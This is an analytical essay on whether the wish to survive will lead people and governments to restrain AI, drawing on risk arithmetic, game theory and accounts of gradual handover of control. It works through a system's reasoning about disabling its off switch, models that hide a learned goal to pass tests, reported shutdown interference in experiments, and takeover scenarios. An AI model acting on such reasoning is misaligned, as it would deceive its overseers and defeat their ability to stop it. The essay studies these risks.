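A person can want to live, believe that AI is dangerous and still keep working on it. Suppose an engineer thinks her work adds one hundredth of a percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone. If she values her own life at $10 million, the extra risk to herself is equivalent to losing $1,000, which is less than a week's pay at a salary of $100,000. Across eight billion people, the same extra risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Her wish to live therefore gives her almost no reason to quit, even though the danger to everyone else is an overwhelming reason to do so.

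The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on them. If the head of a company adds a full percentage point to the risk, his personal cost is 100 times as high, at $100,000, but he may still gain far more than that. Readly's *Facing ai extinction* (2023) suggests that many people would use a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

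Investors have even less reason to hold back. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and buyers pushed them 17% above the offer price, although people at the company had warned that AI could kill everyone. The Business Times called this "both perverse and sensible". Investors may make money if the fears are overblown, and nobody will be around to regret the purchase if they are justified. A small investor who thinks her own money makes no difference therefore has no selfish reason to prefer a safer company's shares, though she might decide to spend the money while she can. Together, however, investors make it easier for Anthropic to raise money and grow.

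The share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think AI is safe. Some no doubt do, but an investor could fully accept Hubinger's warning and still buy the shares.

### When the wish to live favours haste

Bostrom accepts that the best date to launch superintelligence is earlier for old and seriously ill people than for the young and healthy, which is a problem for the survival argument. Suppose superintelligence will either kill everyone or cure every disease, and the chance that it kills everyone is 20% today but would fall to 5% after a five-year pause. A healthy 30-year-old will almost certainly live through the pause, so the pause raises her chance of a long life from 80% to about 94%. A man with two years to live has an 80% chance of a cure without the pause and almost no chance with it.

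Both of them want to live, but if they think only of themselves, they should support opposite policies. But many dying people care more about their children than about a small chance of a cure, and hardly anyone should be as confident of the cure as this example assumes. Still, we can't assume that everyone who wants to live supports restraint.

### Would a few informed leaders be enough?

Supporters of the survival argument can accept most of this and reply that the public's instincts hardly matter. A health minister doesn't need to feel afraid of a virus to order a vaccine. Likewise, a head of government needs only to understand the danger of AI and have the power to act on it. Participants in one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys seemed to agree that governments have this power, rating them the most able to reduce the risk of extinction and ordinary citizens the least able.

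There are not many governments to persuade, either. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think these two countries, if concerned enough, could bring in nearly all the others. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

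In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments said that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. The Korea Times treats this as a precedent, and it does show that rivals can recognise a common interest. But neither government had to give up a weapon or a profitable product, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would make such a sacrifice to limit their strongest AI systems.

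Even the best-known pessimists rely on a version of this argument. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity can "hit the brakes" on AI development if people first face the danger. Mounk found Soares too pessimistic about what AI would do and very optimistic about what governments could do. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more relaxed believers in the survival argument mainly because they think people will need a great deal of persuasion to recognize the danger.

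In November 2026, Hinton had a chance to persuade the 27 leaders of the European Union, whom he was due to brief in Dublin at their first summit devoted to AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Two days earlier he said he would tell them about Paul Christiano's view that AI might outsmart people within 18 months, and added, "we'll see how they react." The leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and a dispute about peace talks over Ukraine threatened to take over the day, which suggests that leaders, too, can worry about only so much at once. The European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could not stop the race alone even if Hinton convinced all 27 of them.

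Christiano is a better test of whether understanding is enough, because he believes the danger is serious and has some power to act on it. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that most people in the room would most likely die because of an AI accident. He also sits on the OpenAI committee that has the final say on whether the company releases a new model. A veto over releases is valuable, but it can't prevent harm done during testing and doesn't apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

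Hinton's remark about company heads is also a problem for this reply. If he is right that some of them understand the risks and carry on for the money, explaining the danger to powerful people will not always work. Heads of government may be easier to persuade because they would lose their power in a takeover, but they are also afraid of losing to each other. Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

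The wish to live therefore gives leaders a motive to prevent a takeover, and a strong one if they think it could happen within a few years. But they may still not know whether a rival has stopped racing. Kluth points out that each side has to assume the other might cheat, so two leaders who both fear a takeover could still decide it is safer to keep going. Leaders also need to become worried while they can still switch the systems off. Hinton's gut feeling in November 2026 was that "we're still in control".

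## The argument that people will give up control to more powerful systems

The survival argument depends on people still being in control, as Hinton feels they are. Critics think people will lose control, either because a more capable AI system seizes it or because people hand it over bit by bit, with somebody benefiting at every step.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Neither explained why a machine might not be docile.

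In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and becomes more capable. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it "instrumental convergence", because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. He also argued that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a more ordinary example: an AI system meant to clean a factory is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs.

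This argument applies even to a system that has no fear of death and whose only goal is to finish its task. Suppose such a system has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 81%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90% if nobody noticed. But if people had a 20% chance of catching the tampering and would then shut the system down, its chance would fall to 72%, so it would leave the switch alone. With these numbers, tampering improves the system's chance of finishing only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

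*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats power-seeking as dependent on the system and the constraints around it, not as something every capable AI will do. That seems right, but a system that gets better at planning will probably also get better at hiding what it does, so a safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next. Safety therefore depends on whether people's ability to monitor and interrupt AI grows as fast as AI's capabilities. The paper calls the difference the "capability-control gap", and there is no agreed way to measure either capability or control.

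### Gorillas, and goals that nobody wrote

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compared the builders of superintelligence to gorillas. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent than gorillas, and whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on us. Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but people clear the forests they live in for farms and mines.

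The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone meaning it harm. But gorillas had no influence over what humans would care about, while developers train their AI systems and can test them before release.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference helps less than we would hope. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the examples it sees, but nobody writes its goals into those numbers or can reliably read them off afterwards. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide none. An AI system might likewise learn to pursue something that matches its developers' wishes during training but no longer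 matches them once the system has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with such goals to use up the resources people need to live, and they don't think people could stop it.

Thompson explains why testing might not reveal the problem. Developers can give a system the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. They can also specify the right goal but get a system that has learned a different one, which is an inner alignment failure. An advanced system that had learned a different goal would have a reason to behave well during training, since its developers would otherwise change it. A safe system and one hiding its goal would therefore pass the same tests. This also makes the theory hard to refute, which sceptics reasonably count against it.

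To test whether current models resist being switched off, researchers typically give a model a task in an artificial setting and let it discover that a shutdown is coming. Some models have interfered with the shutdown in some of these tests. Some researchers regard this as an early sign of what Omohundro predicted. Others reply that the model had conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and gave the wrong one priority. Clearer instructions have stopped the behaviour in some cases but not others. A model might also be imitating the many stories about rebellious computers in its training data. These tests are poor evidence that today's models have a lasting wish to survive. But the cause, whether a hidden goal or a misunderstanding, may matter little to people who need to stop a system quickly.

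### Control handed over because it pays

People can lose control without any machine rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Voting, strikes and boycotts also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

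A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The decline might not be obvious at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything.

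Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who live off oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same of governments that live off taxes on AI profits. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow his orders, and they can refuse. If AI systems watched the population and broke up protests for him, he would not have to worry about them refusing.

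How people could lose control of culture is less obvious. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going even after it ruined its followers. People also have reasons to let AI into their lives, because an AI companion can offer patience and affection that many of them don't get from anyone else.

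Kulveit and colleagues worry that using one of these systems to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. People might still live comfortably for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people are rich but no longer decide where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford what they need to live.

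### A ministry that stops needing its staff

Suppose a ministry decides 40,000 applications for disability benefits every week. Each application takes a caseworker half an hour, so the ministry needs 500 full-time caseworkers. It then introduces an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

| What the ministry does | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts every decision and a caseworker signs it | Applicants wait one week instead of eight | Very little, since staff can reject a draft |
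| Caseworkers check only the cases AI marks as doubtful | 100 caseworkers can do the work of 500 | Nobody reads most decisions |
| The ministry stops training new caseworkers | It saves the cost of training | Within ten years, few people can decide a hard case alone |
| AI drafts changes to the rules and applies them overnight | It closes loopholes in days | Lawyers and members of parliament need AI to understand the rules |
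| The ministry closes its manual backup system | It can spend more on benefits | It can't switch off the AI without stopping payments |

A sensible minister could defend every row of this table. The third row is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over, which makes the machines more necessary. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI system's markings, while senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The AI is then trained on the doctors' confirmations, so each side's readings increase confidence in the other's.

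The ministry also has an oversight board. If its members read 40 decisions a week, they see one in a thousand. Suppose they still discover that the system is wrongly rejecting people with a rare illness. They have the legal power to shut the system down, but then three million people would not receive their money on Friday, and only a few retired caseworkers remember how to do the job. So the board asks for a correction. The AI system drafts it, and the board needs another AI system to check it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of outcome when they write that boards might survive but struggle to exercise real control.

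A ministry can choose to be slow, but a company that insists on human decisions may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and an army that insists on them may lose a war. According to VOA, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement includes this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision, but he is in much the same position as the ministry's board.

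### Why the wish to live might not help

The minister in this story chooses between an eight-week wait and a one-week wait, and no one ever has to choose between living and dying. Her wish to live gives her no reason to prefer the longer wait, and voters who want their payments sooner will probably reward her for the shorter one. If 40 such steps each took away only 3% of the control people still had, they would end up with less than a third of it. We can't really measure control this way, but the example shows how steps that are each too small to worry about can add up to a large loss.

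People may therefore become alarmed too late to act. Laws and ethics boards need inspectors who understand the systems, judges who can follow the evidence, and police who will act on a ruling. If AI systems also do most of that work, people may have no practical way to enforce even the laws that support them. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that gain from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying, so resistance becomes harder as the need for it grows.

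Delegation doesn't always lead to this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The ministry could have kept 100 trained caseworkers and run one district without AI each year as a drill. That would have cost money and brought no visible benefit in most years, but governments already pay for fire brigades on similar terms. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, so that people notice the trend earlier. But they also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process as a whole.

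### What AI developers already delegate

Anthropic rates its AI research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or worked alongside people in more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is a risk.

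Delegation of programming has gone further. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing the code has become the bottleneck, because people can't read as fast as Claude writes. The headline of The Decoder's article on the same announcement puts Claude's share of the code above 90%. Either way, Anthropic now has a strong incentive to let AI do more of the reviewing, much as the ministry had when caseworkers agreed with nearly every draft.

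AI already does most of the monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another automatic system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Business Today adds that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. On these figures, people read roughly one flagged transcript for every one to two million the system checks.

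Staff also see some of the work firsthand, and no company could have people read everything 30,000 agents do. The automatic monitors may well miss less than tired humans would. But the arrangement works only if the monitors are reliable, and people have less and less chance to check that. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the numbers, since we can't say whether its rivals keep a closer watch.

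Anthropic thinks it is still in control. According to The Decoder, the company sketches three futures: progress stalls, AI makes people far more productive while they keep setting the direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself on the middle path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If 100 people direct the work of 100,000, each is responsible for what 1,000 people used to produce. They might still set the overall direction, as a general does, but a general can rely on thousands of officers who understand the orders and could object to them.

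Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are. He considers it lazy to assume, as is common in the industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining task is to make it safe. He still thinks a good future is possible if the whole industry leaves what he calls the "default path".

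Wang offers more of an intuition than an argument, since nobody knows what a thousand times smarter would mean. His warning is notable mainly because he is building the technology. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* observes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. The next day, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and praised Meta's record on safety. He also pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg wants every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to serving customers instead of to self-improving AI. That might make AI suddenly seizing control less likely, but it would do little to prevent the kind of handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens because AI serves customers so well.

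### Power, and people who push back

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that power depends on more than intelligence is a good reply to the idea that AI will seize control. A brilliant system in a locked data centre has no army, and people in many countries would try to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* goes further and demands that anyone who predicts extinction explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each. Nobody has provided that evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point is much weaker if people hand control over, because they would already have given the system power over payments, the power grid and weapons, and it wouldn't have to win that power by being clever.

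Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios where people give up control to AI, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition and every feedback loop makes things worse. Real societies also have feedback that slows change, such as protests, new laws and stubbornness. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

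This criticism is fair and gives the survival argument some support. In the ministry, wrongly rejected applicants might protest in the second year, when hundreds of experienced caseworkers could still take over the work. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that people and organisations who resist will lose out to those who don't, which is plausible for companies and less so for voters. A backlash could also lead just as well to conflict as to restraint, with both sides hurrying to give their AI systems more power.

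### Could AI simply care about us?

Current models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and developers then reward them for answers people like. Perhaps they pick up human values in the process, in which case a superintelligence would be much less alien than a paperclip maximiser. Today's models usually try to help, which is some evidence for this view, although the attack on Hugging Face is evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system can understand human values without acting on them, as a con man does.

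Russell proposes instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want. For such a machine, someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that it is probably doing something wrong, so allowing the shutdown serves its goal. This removes the incentive to avoid shutdown in the earlier example, without anyone having to catch the machine tampering. But a machine that became confident it understood people's interests better than they do would again have a reason to keep running.

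Hinton bases his hope for "maternal instincts" on the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, a mother and her baby. He says evolution achieved this by making the mother care, and that an AI that cared about people in the same way wouldn't want to lose the feeling even if it could rewrite itself. He admits that nobody knows how to build this kind of care into AI. The comparison is also only partly reassuring, because a baby has little control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where they live and what it eats, and she expects it to grow up and take over. People under the care of a superintelligence might be safe and loved but permanently disempowered.

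People can hand over control even when AI systems do what their owners ask. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI systems that book restaurant tables for their users. Each makes fake bookings to keep its options open, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, although every system has followed its owner's instructions. Even if the ministry's AI system were perfectly obedient, the minister would still be unable to do without it.

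### Would a selfish superintelligence spare us?

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks AI would have little reason to get rid of people. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (Stock, 2026), an extract from his new book, he argues that machines would do better in space than on a wet planet, and that people already work day and night to build the chips and power stations an AI would want. He also describes how an AI could eliminate us anyway. It would wait a century while people came to depend on it for everything, and then turn itself off. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but he describes a complete handover of control about as clearly as any pessimist has.

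Thompson, an economist, works out the incentives more carefully. He grants the pessimists most of their claims, including a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants what they have (zinc, in his example). He then asks when it would still be better off leaving them something. If governments can punish theft without unacceptable losses, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they stay.

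If people can't leave, their protection depends on the AI's patience. It can take everything now, after which people have little reason to produce more, or tax them lightly forever. Taxing is better for the AI if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

*S* is what the superintelligence gains in the year it takes everything, *s* is what it can take in each later year, and *T* is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is how much it values a payment next year relative to the same payment today. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, it taxes people instead of taking everything when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that building AI with only short-term goals, which some researchers recommend to make it less likely to seek power, could make a strong system more destructive.

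In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take from people. They can then produce only what they need to survive, which leaves hardly anything to steal, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. If trading would bring it 50 and ignoring people would bring it 40, it pays if it values a later delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it leaves them alone in poverty. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient.

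The model is a useful correction to the idea that power plus indifference must end in extinction. But its result depends heavily on the assumption that people keep providing the AI with more than it could get from the same resources without them. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI uses the same land and energy to run robots that produce 50 a year. That is more than the tax of 40, so it gains in the first year and every later year. Patience would then give the AI more reason to take everything, since a patient AI cares more about the later years.

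Thompson answers that even a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than mining zinc, and could leave that to people, who are relatively good at it. This principle, comparative advantage, explains why a busy lawyer hires a typist even if she types faster than the typist does. But it shows only that people's work would be worth something, not that it would be worth more than the food, land and energy they need. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers kept far fewer of them once the feed was worth more than the work. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, though it isn't clear what they could offer such an AI.

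Even Thompson's better outcomes would not satisfy most people who hope humanity will stay in control. He compares the patient superintelligence to a rational autocrat or, in the grimmest case, a slave owner who provides healthcare because healthy slaves produce more. People would survive, which someone who worries only about extinction could call a success, but they might never get control back.

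## When rivals hold back: game theory and experiments

Whether people keep control of AI depends partly on what rival developers do while they can still switch their systems off. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It helps us work out when rivals' shared wish to survive is enough to make them hold back.

### Two developers and one risk

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. Winning the race is worth +10 and losing it −5, so if both race with equal chances, each averages +2.5. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that takes 100 from each developer's score. The numbers are invented. The table shows a developer's average score for two values of *p*.

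| Developer | Rival | Result if *p* is 5% | Result if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 0 | 0 |
| races | holds back | +4.5 | −12 |
| holds back | races | −9.8 | −24 |
| races | races | −2.6 | −18 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, even after the developers count the chance of their own deaths. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer loses 2.6 by racing and 9.8 by holding back. So both race and lose 2.6 each, although they would have done better if both had held back. Game theorists call this kind of collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma.

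At 20%, a developer whose rival holds back no longer wants to race, because winning isn't worth the risk. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and the developer would rather win than lose. Each developer therefore does what it expects the other to do, which makes this a trust dilemma.

The game changes when 10(1 − *p*) equals 100*p*, at a risk of about 9%. The researchers' median P(doom) was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the next survey. These figures fall on either side of 9% only by coincidence, because the payoffs are invented, but they show how a modest change in belief could turn one kind of game into the other.

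Above 9%, the developer still has to decide how far to trust its rival. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

*q*(110*p* − 10) > 7.5(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The left side is the expected gain from not starting a race, and the right side is the expected loss from falling behind in a race that happens anyway. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will too. With a 20% risk it needs to be 33% sure, and with a 50% risk only 8%.

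Someone who dreads a rival's victory needs much more trust. If losing the race were as bad as the catastrophe itself, the trust required would rise from 33% to 79%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes their warning.

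The two developers may also disagree about the risk, *p*, and the one that thinks it is lower can then start a race that the other considers terrible. Suppose one believes the risk is 5% and the other 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because it would rather lose 18 than 24.

All of this assumes that a second racer adds no danger, much as Musk did when he said that AI was happening with or without him. If each racing developer instead brought its own separate 10% risk of catastrophe, the average loss would be 17 from joining a race and 14.5 from staying out, so a developer should hold back even if it expects its rival to race.

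Rivals who face the same choice many times can also do better, because each can punish the other by racing in the next round. Developers release new models every few months, so they might build trust this way. But the threat stops working if one rival can win for good, because the loser then has no later round in which to punish the winner.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster and so more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does.

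They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the value of losing to a safe rival at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be much larger than 1. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best answer to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^−*B*) / 2*r* − 1

and the best answer even to a rival that races if

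*C* ≥ (1 − *r*)*W*(e^*B* − 1) / 2*r* − 1

Here *r* is the 15% risk from racing, and *B* is *r* divided by σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. They describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ really measures how much luck affects who wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners. The formulas give these limits:

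| Assumptions | Both race | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little luck (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |

On the same scale, *C* is about 6.3 for the two developers, because losing was 15 points worse than winning and the catastrophe was 95 points worse than losing. Under the first row's assumptions, they are in a trust dilemma, and a pause is possible but not certain.

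A fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", can occur when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The other state races because that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

But a clear lead can also help. If *C* is 6.3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, pauses too. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to get well ahead and then spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China wouldn't start a war to prevent that lead, and that Washington would want to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

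The model's relevance to a real moratorium depends on what "pause" means. In the formulas, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first. If both pause, one of them still builds it, with no risk at all. Pausing in this sense seems closer to slow, very careful development than to a ban. The assumption that a joint pause removes all risk also makes pausing look more attractive than it would be if nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe.

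If the risk is 5% instead of 15% and the other assumptions in the first row stay the same, racing is the only stable outcome until *C* reaches 2.9, rather than 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert warnings, government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed a risk to humanity. This is rather weak evidence about *C*, since people may have come to think a catastrophe is more likely without thinking it would be any worse. Poll respondents also don't decide whether to race or pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election every four years may not act in the country's long-term interest.

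Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These facts don't affect the algebra, but they are reasons to check the assumptions carefully. The paper refutes the claim that self-interested states must always race, but it cannot show which row of the table, or which value of *C*, describes the United States and China.

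### Can each side check on the other?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who favor one. Suppose the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and every government understands this and wants above all to survive. The leading country's rivals then have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that built it if people lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is so dangerous for everyone involved that each government should prefer to hold back if the other does.

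In their example, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. But they chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, and the threshold is low mainly because 10 is much larger than 2.

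In another of their examples, the United States decides to build superintelligence despite the risk to humanity. It believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. But if it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If inspections could lower the 20% to 5%, the same reasoning would lead the United States to hold back.

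Such inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this trade-off the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman accept that it probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, because armies and civilians use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from space.

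That was easier to believe in 2024. Anthropic now uses Claude both to serve customers and to speed up its AI research, so an inspector can learn little about what happens inside a data centre by looking at it from outside. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement that relied on counting chips might therefore work only for a time.

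In a trust dilemma, a country that believes its rival is racing will race too, so people also have reason to be careful about what they say. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that American companies with an interest in light regulation have promoted much of the talk of a race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

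Some evidence supports the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plans don't show what the Chinese government wants, but an American official who already expects a race could easily think they do.

### A race to cut corners

Rivals who have decided to race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest scorer builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also feel some enmity *e* towards each other. At *e* =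 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/*en*, so the risk of disaster is

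1 − μ/*en*

or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk. It falls when μ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the results when μ is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
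| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

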